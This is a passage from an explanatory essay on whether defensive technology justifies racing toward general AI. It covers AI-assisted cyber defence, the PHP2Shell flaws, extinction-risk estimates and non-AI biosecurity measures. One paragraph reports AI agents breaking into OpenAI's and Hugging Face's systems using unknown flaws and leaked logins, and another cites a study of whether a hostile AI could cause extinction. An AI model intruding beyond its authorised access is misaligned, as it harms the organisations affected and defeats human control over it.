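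The approach requires predicting which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such predictions are most reliable for technologies with simple, direct effects and least reliable for general-purpose ones, which include the most capable AI.

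Speeding up a defence is often easier than banning a dangerous technology. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, whereas a useful defence may need only one funder who recognizes its value. Sustained investment can also make a defence cheaper. The price of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total sales, which amounts to almost 90% over ten doublings. But markets don't always favour protective technology. Nielsen (2024) describes the underlying problem as how to align the institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technology development.

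### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularized a version of this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people from disease, physical attack, hacking and misinformation, without giving more power to a central authority. He argues that where attacking is easier than defending, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes power and never gives it up.

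In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responds to members of the AI safety community, whose criticism he found the most compelling. They had told him that superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up defences. He first suggests legal liability for the harm AI does. Owners of equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe could also be liable, which would give them a strong reason to improve their security.

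If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could be built to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. His proposal combines defensive technology with a possible pause because AI might advance too quickly for defences to be built in time.

### AI tools for safety and coordination

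*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, applies the same reasoning to different uses of AI. It recommends speeding up tools that help people anticipate events, help groups cooperate, or target particular dangers. For example, a good AI assistant might help leaders make sense of a crisis, and automated negotiation might help companies or countries find an alternative to racing and commit to it.

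In a comment on the proposal, Dougherty (2025) quotes its argument that safety methods might keep up with more complex AI systems if companies automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research. The same AI models could speed up both kinds of research, so which is automated first depends on what companies use the models for. A cap on computing power for capabilities research, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would encourage companies to automate safety research first.

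It is uncertain how well these tools would work. An AI negotiator cannot make a government want an agreement, and a forecast helps only if leaders trust it. The evidence is better for software security tools, because engineers can check whether a flaw is real and whether a repair works.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize helping society adapt to AI more than restricting it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on who can build powerful AI are hard to enforce and make society depend on a few companies, whose failures could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To stop AI-written phishing emails, for instance, they would rely on email filters and browser warnings, because a request for a model to write an email often doesn't include enough information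 to determine how someone will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years has less reason to rely on adaptation. Resilience also depends on surviving failures and learning from them, which is possible after fraud or most cyberattacks but not after extinction. Even so, ordinary defences could help prevent an AI catastrophe, since better computer security would make it harder for an AI to spread across the internet.

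### When a technology favours defence

A technology may favour one side because attack and defence take different amounts of effort. An attacker may need only one flaw in a program, while its defenders have to find them all. It also matters whether both sides can use the technology. An air filter is of little use to an attacker, but software that finds flaws is as useful to a thief as to a programmer.

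Defences also have to reach people in time. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) argues that AI will probably favour defence eventually, especially in phones, web browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to repair, so a few years of constant hacks may come first. People may not use a defence even when they have it. Sandberg notes that US military officers resented the coded locks on nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

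The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied this in their 2019 paper *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* In their simple models of invasions and software attacks, extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

A hypothetical program with ten flaws shows why. Suppose attackers and defenders each have a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and defenders repair what they find before anyone can exploit it. Attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that defenders missed, which has a probability of

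1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers can break in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When attackers and defenders both search poorly for flaws, attackers rarely find any. As both sides improve, attackers at first find more flaws that defenders have missed, but eventually defenders become so thorough that few flaws are left.

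A lead for defenders makes a large difference in the middle of this range. If defenders find 90% of flaws while attackers find only 50%, the chance of a successful attack is 40%. If attackers then catch up to 90%, it rises to 61%, still well below the 94% chance when both sides find only 50%. These figures apply only to computers whose owners install the repairs.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

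In October 2026, AI-assisted defence faced an unusually large test when maintainers released emergency fixes for PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Two flaws let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Tredger (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* that researchers had suspected a problem in 2024 but couldn't work out how to exploit it.

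*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first of two critical PHP flaws in August, during an audit funded by OpenAI and with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. AI-assisted researchers had working attacks within two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws a few weeks after Calif, using Google and OpenAI models.

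OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's maintainers, security researchers and companies such as Cloudflare spent two months preparing fixes and other protections. But details leaked before the planned disclosure. During the two days before the fixes were ready, many websites went offline, and the cyber agencies of the European Union and Britain advised organizations to disconnect vulnerable systems.

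Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws when PHP released patches on October 21. By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

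The defenders found the flaws first and had most of two months to prepare, which probably prevented a much worse emergency. Calif used only generally available models, so this lead didn't come from a secret one. Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. The defenders' other advantages were funding for the audit and time to work on repairs before outsiders learned of the flaws.

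That time could easily have been shorter. If Wiz could find the flaws within weeks of Calif, a well-equipped attacker might have done so too. Sharing the discovery also created a risk of leaks. If 50 organizations learned of a flaw and each had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of them first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

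### Early access for defenders

AI companies can also give defenders an advantage by letting them use new models before the public. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, writes that in 2026 OpenAI, the company he co-founded, began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a run in which the company's cyber model found 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system used on many servers, and wrote a repair for each. The flaws would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

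After a fix is written, maintainers still have to check it and users have to install it. Large numbers of AI-generated bug reports could overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. For this reason, security engineers in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme review findings before passing them on to maintainers, and help them develop the fixes.

Early access is also temporary. Brockman says the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models trail those of the best models by a few months. Epoch AI estimates the gap at six to seven months. That is longer than the two months it took to prepare the PHP repairs, but much shorter than the life of a car or an electrical transformer. Defenders of older equipment may have to disconnect it or shield it behind other systems, because they can't repair it before attackers catch up.

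Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidized access for defenders with few resources, but it still controls who gets its most capable cyber tools. Buterin wants defensive technology to avoid this kind of central control. Giving everyone access at once would remove that control, but it would also remove the defenders' head start.

### Whether defence is a reason to race

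Supporters of racing can argue that effective defence requires the most capable AI. OpenAI reports that stronger models found more flaws in Linux, so defenders with older models would miss some that attackers might later find. As open-weight models improve, defenders would need still better models to stay ahead of attackers.

But defenders have not yet made full use of existing models, which can improve security without any advance at the frontier. Brockman asked a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-5.6 Sol, by then publicly available, to examine his simple personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them within an hour, although many were probably not exploitable on their own. The PHP flaws also remained until someone paid experts to look for them with a public model.

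Faster AI progress can leave defenders worse off. Suppose a new generation of models appears every six months, attackers get equivalent models six months later, and defenders need nine months to find and repair the flaws each generation reveals. Attackers would then have three months to exploit each generation's flaws, so they could do so half the time. If new generations came once a year with the same six-month lag, that share would fall to a quarter. If slower progress also lengthened the lag to nine months, defenders could finish each round of repairs before attackers got equivalent models. These figures are hypothetical, but repairs depend partly on people and testing, which don't speed up as much as AI's discovery of flaws.

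The most capable models can also carry out attacks themselves. Brockman describes how a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and then into those of another company, Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. He says the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated its own models. Building a better model for defenders therefore creates some risk even if no criminal ever gets hold of it.

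Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software has a specified property. A correct proof holds however capable the attacker's AI is, so defenders can protect what it covers without having to match each improvement in attackers' models. In May 2026, Buterin argued that AI would make formal verification one of the most important tools in cybersecurity, Bankless reports. Brockman says OpenAI's models are already good at mathematical proofs, and he expects them to verify software that people found too difficult to verify. But a proof covers only the properties people thought to specify, and an attacker may find a way in that they left out.

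None of this helps a country whose attackers have much better AI than its defenders do. If one country halted all AI development while foreign developers kept advancing, its defenders could eventually fall behind. This is a good reason to keep pace with likely attackers and give defenders the best existing models first, but not to advance as fast as possible. An international slowdown would weaken that reason, because it would also hold back the models available to attackers, except those developed in secret.

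The case for racing is even weaker outside software. Much of the protection against a pandemic would come from physical measures such as masks and air filters, which people can make without AI.

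## How large the nuclear and biological extinction risks are

General AI can at most eliminate nuclear and biological extinction risks, so its benefit here can be no larger than the risks themselves. If nuclear war and pandemics together have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, building an AI that eliminated both risks would be safer than abstaining only if the AI's own extinction risk were below about 1%.

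*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opposes taking extinction risks except on AI that convincingly lowers the total risk of extinction. One commenter replied that, AI aside, the risk of literal extinction "seems vanishingly small for the foreseeable future". If so, AI could remove very little extinction risk from other sources. The main estimates of the combined nuclear and biological risk differ by a factor of about 40.

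### Catastrophe and extinction

A global catastrophe does serious damage to people worldwide, but most catastrophes would leave many survivors. Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the evidence, mentions 10 million deaths and the deaths of 10% of the world's population.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported on in 2023, asked about the risks of both catastrophe and extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. It defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, which would mean the death of more than 99.9999% of people.

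Estimates of pandemic risk depend heavily on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity within five years, a 0.8% chance that one would cause a catastrophe, killing over 10%, and a 0.01% chance that one would cause extinction. Using their catastrophe figure as an extinction risk would therefore overstate the risk by a factor of 80. The tournament's biology experts gave much closer figures, 3% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction.

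### The main estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He reviewed each danger and then judged for himself how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent collapse or dystopia, so his figures for extinction alone would be lower. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low.

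In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made individual forecasts, argued about them in teams over several months, and could then revise them. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 alongside Ord's figures for roughly 2120. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report most of the tournament results.

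| Danger | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Domain experts: catastrophe | Domain experts: extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% | 10% |
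| All causes | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% | 16.7% |

Adding the nuclear and pathogen rows gives a combined extinction risk of about 0.09% for the superforecasters and 1.6% for the experts, and an existential risk of 3.4% for Ord. Each total is well below the same source's estimate for AI. By these estimates, an AI that eliminated nuclear and biological risk would still increase the total risk.

The AI figures also include the possibility that general AI never arrives. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk assuming general AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%.

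A defender of racing could reply that general AI might also protect people from dangers missing from the first three rows. The superforecasters' total exceeds their AI figure by about 0.6 percentage points, and nuclear weapons and pathogens account for only a small part of that difference, though medians from separate questions need not add up exactly. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at 1 in 30. The reply is fair, but it bases the case for racing on dangers that nobody has identified, and AI's protective benefit is hardest to test against those.

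More recent estimates support the same conclusion, but the numbers remain uncertain. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI and two from everything else, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the nuclear danger had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while the danger from climate change had fallen.

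The extinction-only timing model gives a best wait of 30 years when the background hazard is 0.1% a year. All these estimates imply a lower hazard. Spread evenly over the period, the combined nuclear and biological risk is about 0.035% a year for Ord, 0.02% for the experts and 0.001% for the superforecasters. With the same assumptions about AI, the best wait grows to 41, 46 and 75 years respectively.

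### Soot, cooling and famine

The chance of a nuclear war is much higher than the chance of extinction from one. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put it at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. The typical participant thought fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk.

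Blast and radiation could kill huge numbers of people but not reach everyone. The main global danger is nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, so harvests would fail and people far from the fighting would starve. In a 2022 study that ÓhÉigeartaigh summarizes, Xia and co-authors estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

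Even the larger war would leave close to 3 billion people alive. To cause extinction, it would have to set off a collapse that killed nearly all of them, including those in remote places and in the Southern Hemisphere, where combatants would probably have fewer targets.

Scientists disagree about how much soot the fires would produce and how far it would spread. A 2019 study by Reisner and co-authors predicted less soot, a narrower spread and milder effects on the climate. The outcome depends partly on which weapons the combatants use, where and in what season. Volcanic eruptions offer some evidence of how particles in the upper atmosphere affect the climate, but may be a poor guide to smoke from cities. Some tournament participants also noted that many nuclear-winter researchers had campaigned for arms control, though they could not tell whether the campaigning had influenced the models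 or the other way around.

This dispute may explain much of the disagreement about extinction. The tournament's nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction over seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study he led at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, on whether a hostile AI could cause human extinction if it tried. The study did not estimate how likely this was. The team concluded that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Even if the AI targeted the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed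 the dinosaurs. A war in which governments target each other rather than humanity as a whole should be even less likely to kill everyone.

### Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Snyder-Beattie and co-authors used the survival of the genus *Homo* to calculate in 2019 that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity each year, or about 0.01% a century. Modern travel and fragile supply chains make this survival record a less reliable guide to pandemics. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic alone could kill everyone.

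That record offers little reassurance about engineered pathogens. Advances in biology could let people, even in small groups, make agents more dangerous than any in nature. RAND's team judged that pathogens, unlike nuclear weapons, were a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

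The study also found that extinction was plausible in its scenarios only if somebody intended it, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable. Few people want that, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to kill everyone except its own members, tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. Many tournament participants pointed out that governments have less reason to use a disease they cannot aim. The risk therefore depends on whether the few people who would want such a disaster gain the ability to cause one.

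Mirror bacteria could be a different kind of danger. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. They warned that mirror bacteria would probably evade natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which could let them spread widely and cause lethal infections.

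This weakens the argument that isolated communities would survive, because an organism that spread through the environment could reach them without infected travellers. But the warning concerns something nobody has built, and it includes no probability of extinction. It also came after Ord's book and the tournament, so their figures for engineered pathogens may not reflect it.

### AI's contribution to biological risk

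AI could make biological attacks easier by giving more people expert help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain capabilities. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that the experts' estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year.

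These figures are for epidemics far too small to threaten extinction. The fivefold increase may not apply to the worst attacks, which would require much more than expert advice. Still, the increase is a reason not to treat biological risk as fixed when deciding whether to build general AI.

A fair estimate of how much AI reduces extinction risk has to include the risk that AI adds. Suppose the extinction risk from engineered pathogens would be 1% without advanced AI, that AI raises it to 5%, and that AI-designed defences then cut it to 2%. Someone who started from 5% would credit AI with removing three percentage points of risk, even though the risk would be twice as high as it would have been without advanced AI.

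The tournament figures do not separate AI risk from background risk. Participants forecast what would happen overall, so their biological forecasts may already include some effects of AI. The biology experts' median forecast was that no government or other group would use a bioweapon to kill over 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If so, part of that 1% is AI risk rather than background risk.

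### Why the estimates are weak

As with AI risk, there are no past extinctions to count. Forecasters disagreed even on a starting point for estimating the risk of nuclear war. Some counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, while others counted zero catastrophes. One team noted that such choices could change an estimate tenfold or more.

In a survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such probabilities.

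The choice of respondents may also push the figures up or down. The tournament recruited some of its experts through organizations that study existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only seven biology experts completed the final survey, so the 1% figure for engineered pathogens is based on very few responses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much estimates can differ between groups. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% for AI-caused extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question in 2023.

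The superforecasters' record does not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that they and the experts had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. Success on short-range questions also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

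The two dangers also affect each other. A nuclear war that left billions of survivors could destroy the laboratories and governments needed to fight a pandemic, or lead someone to release stored bioweapons. Separate estimates of each danger can miss such combinations. Reducing the chance of war would therefore also lower biological risk, whether or not anyone built general AI.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risk. The case for racing looks strongest when someone combines a high background risk with a low AI risk. With the experts' combined nuclear and biological risk of 1.6% and the superforecasters' AI risk of 0.38%, general AI would only have to remove about a quarter of the background risk to offset its own risk. If its own risk were 1%, the superforecasters' figure once general AI has arrived, it would have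 to remove almost two-thirds. Someone could defend combining the experts' background risk with the superforecasters' AI risk, but would have to explain why the experts are right about pathogens and wrong about AI.

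## Reducing biological risk without general AI

The more biological risk other measures can remove, the less is left for general AI to remove. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts those measures into three groups. Delay keeps dangerous materials and knowledge from people who would misuse them, detection finds an outbreak while it is small, and defence stops people from becoming infected. Esvelt thinks the three together could make civilization "virtually immune" to the catastrophic misuse of biology. None of them requires general AI, although narrow AI already helps with some.

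### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely buy DNA made to order, for example to develop vaccines. To screen an order, the seller checks whether the requested sequence matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access to dangerous agents more than 100-fold.

Screening is not yet universal. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen voluntarily and supply about 80% of the world market. Esvelt presumes that other sellers skip screening because software raises many false alarms and experts are expensive. The law differs between the main jurisdictions:

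| Jurisdiction | Legal position | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers they buy from |
| European Union | Regulation proposed in December 2025 | Would cover all sellers of listed products |
| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody is legally bound |

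The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organization, describes the American rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test the suppliers. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

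The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a future administration could revise it. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the gap. NIST's duties under the policy also depend on available funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new rules, Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the policy real progress but doubts that the funding is secure, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

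The proposed EU regulation would go further by requiring sellers to verify each customer's identity and need, refuse suspicious orders and report them to the authorities, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, cite a RAND Europe estimate that mandatory screening would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for each euro spent, compared with €193 million a year from voluntary measures. The totals depend on the likelihood and cost of a disaster, which are very uncertain, but the 24-fold difference is a strong argument for a legal requirement.

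The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a government progress report published in July, commits the government to deciding within a year whether to turn the guidance into law. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers are considering such a law, but that one country can achieve little unless other centres of DNA production do the same.

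Existing screening failed at least one serious test, in which MIT researchers overseen by Esvelt managed to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from several commercial suppliers. According to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, suppliers have been able to take blinded, pass-or-fail tests of their screening software since October 2025. Testing the whole process is harder because staff have to judge whether a customer is legitimate, and there are few agreed standards for doing so.

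*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two targets for 2030: more than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting those targets would still leave gaps, and an attacker would look for the weakest seller instead of choosing one at random. Reporting an order is therefore as important as refusing it, because a refused customer may quietly try another seller, and a report gives the police a chance to investigate.

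### Restricting dangerous research and preventing mirror life

Screening works only for dangers already on a list. Esvelt also wants governments to stop paying for research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics, and to agree on a treaty modelled on the nuclear test bans. He would make laboratories insure against catastrophic accidents, so that the price of risky work reflected the harm it could do to others.

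The United States has adopted part of this programme. A policy of July 28 bars federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). The term covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes an agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, or has one of several similar outcomes. The policy applies to any agent, not just the short list of pathogens covered by earlier rules. Researchers whose work might qualify must first assess its risks and benefits, and a single independent board will oversee all federal agencies. Agencies had until late October to set up the board and until late November to publish guidance. Like the screening policy, the ban does not cover privately funded work.

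Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are a special case because protection would depend almost entirely on preventing their creation. Respirators and clean indoor air would not protect crops or people exposed outdoors. But prevention should be unusually easy. The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 thought that creating them was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments. No industry depends on them, and a few research funders could greatly delay their creation by refusing to pay for it.

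So far, the effort to prevent the creation of mirror organisms relies mostly on scientists' restraint. The US policy's broad definition might cover some of the work, though its seven listed outcomes don't mention mirror organisms. The UK government treats mirror biology as a longer-term risk and promises to work on it with experts, but it doesn't propose a ban. The obstacle is the lack of laws and international agreement, neither of which requires a technical advance.

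### Finding a new pathogen early

Untargeted sequencing reads the genetic fragments of everything in a sample, such as airport wastewater, whereas a standard laboratory test looks for one known pathogen. Software then searches for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. Esvelt argues that no pandemic could escape such a system indefinitely, since every pandemic agent carries genetic material and has to spread. This monitoring would be most valuable against an infection like HIV, which can reach millions of people before anyone falls ill.

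The drawback of sequencing is its low sensitivity when few people carry a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that a new virus accounts for one in ten million genetic fragments in a sample when 1% of travellers carry it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about 100 from the virus. It must read ten billion to find as many when only 0.1% of travellers carry it. If infections double every three days, this tenfold increase in sequencing brings the warning forward by about ten days. Because earlier warning requires so much more sequencing, the price of sequencing largely determines how early a warning can come.

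Esvelt estimated in 2022 that monitoring wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. A basic global network at major airports, using wastewater, air filters or samples from flight crews, might cost tens of millions. Targeted tests could then map the spread of anything the network detected.

Britain already runs parts of such a system. Its wastewater programme covers 31 sites, but it tests only for 12 chosen pathogens and would miss an unknown one. Untargeted sequencing is more advanced in hospitals, with 18 National Health Service sites using it for patients with severe respiratory illness. It produces a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. A related programme found microbes suspected of causing disease in over 90% of about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026.

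These results show that the method can identify what is making hospital patients ill. They provide little evidence of how soon it would detect a new virus in travellers who feel well, which is much harder. Narrow AI helps with the analysis. British officials use specialized tools to study drug resistance in tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might infect people. Adding sampling sites, however, mainly requires money.

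### Why vaccines arrive late

Scientists can now design a vaccine within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. Testing, approving, making and distributing it take far longer, and the G7 countries have set a goal of 100 days. Esvelt thinks even that would be too slow. The omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of the US population and perhaps half of Europe's within 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it in November 2021.

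If design takes one day out of 100, an AI that designed vaccines instantly would save one day. Narrow AI could help much more by designing vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that companies could test and stockpile the vaccines before an outbreak. The UK government reports that a University of Cambridge team developed the first entirely AI-designed vaccine this year, intended to protect against many coronaviruses at once. Esvelt supports such vaccines but would not rely on them, because some viruses may resist every vaccine, as HIV has so far, and a skilled attacker might make one that does.

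### Respirators for essential workers

Esvelt therefore puts physical barriers first. A powered respirator uses a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into a mask. He calculates that someone who shared a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious doses, and that a correctly worn respirator in perfect condition would cut this to one to six. Because the filter works the same way whatever the virus, manufacturers can stockpile respirators before anyone knows what the next pandemic will be.

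He would give respirators first to the people who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare. These workers and those in critical manufacturing make up just over 10% of the US population. To be safe, he suggests equipping one person in seven, or nearly 50 million people in the United States, for less than $300 each. If respirators kept even a small fraction of them alive through the worst imaginable pandemic, humanity would not be close to extinction, and society would have a much better chance of continuing to function.

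The protective equipment Esvelt has in mind does not exist yet. Workers would have to be able to eat and drink while wearing it, take it off without infecting themselves, and trust it enough to go to work while a lethal disease was spreading. Esvelt believes developing it requires good design and large orders more than new science. Governments may be the only buyers able to place such orders.

### Cleaning the air

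Clean air protects everyone in a room, not only those wearing respirators. If the air is well mixed, the concentration of a virus is inversely proportional to how often ventilation replaces the air. Going from three air changes an hour to 20, roughly the rate in an airliner, would cut it by 85%. But ventilating ordinary buildings this much is expensive and often noisy.

Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres, may be a quieter alternative. It kills microbes but barely penetrates the outer layer of human skin and eyes. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a chamber with three air changes an hour. Switching on five lamps lowered the steady level of live bacteria by 98.4%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour.

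A chamber study measures live bacteria in the air, not infections among people who talk at close range and then go home. Field results for germicidal light are less impressive. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in four Australian nursing homes, comparing periods when germicidal ultraviolet appliances were active with periods when they were not. They found no statistically significant reduction on the trial's main measure of respiratory infections, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer infections overall. The trial did not use Eadie's lamps, so it doesn't settle how well far-ultraviolet light would work, but it does give reason not to read the chamber result as a 98% cut in disease.

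Esvelt proposed evaluating far-ultraviolet light by installing lamps at many similar workplaces, switching on a random half, and testing the occupants for infections over a year. Ships would be especially informative, because the people on board mix with few outsiders.

Safety limits also constrain how quickly the light can disinfect air. By Esvelt's figures, a dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90% of airborne pathogens. In 2022 an American standards body allowed up to 478 millijoules a day on the skin. At that limit, spread evenly over eight hours, removing 90% of pathogens would take one to two minutes. At an international body's limit of 23 millijoules, spread over the same period, it would take 21 to 42 minutes. In one safety study, hairless mice prone to skin cancer received 396 millijoules a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks without apparent harm. Larger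 studies could justify higher limits or reveal a danger that rules them out.

### Combining measures

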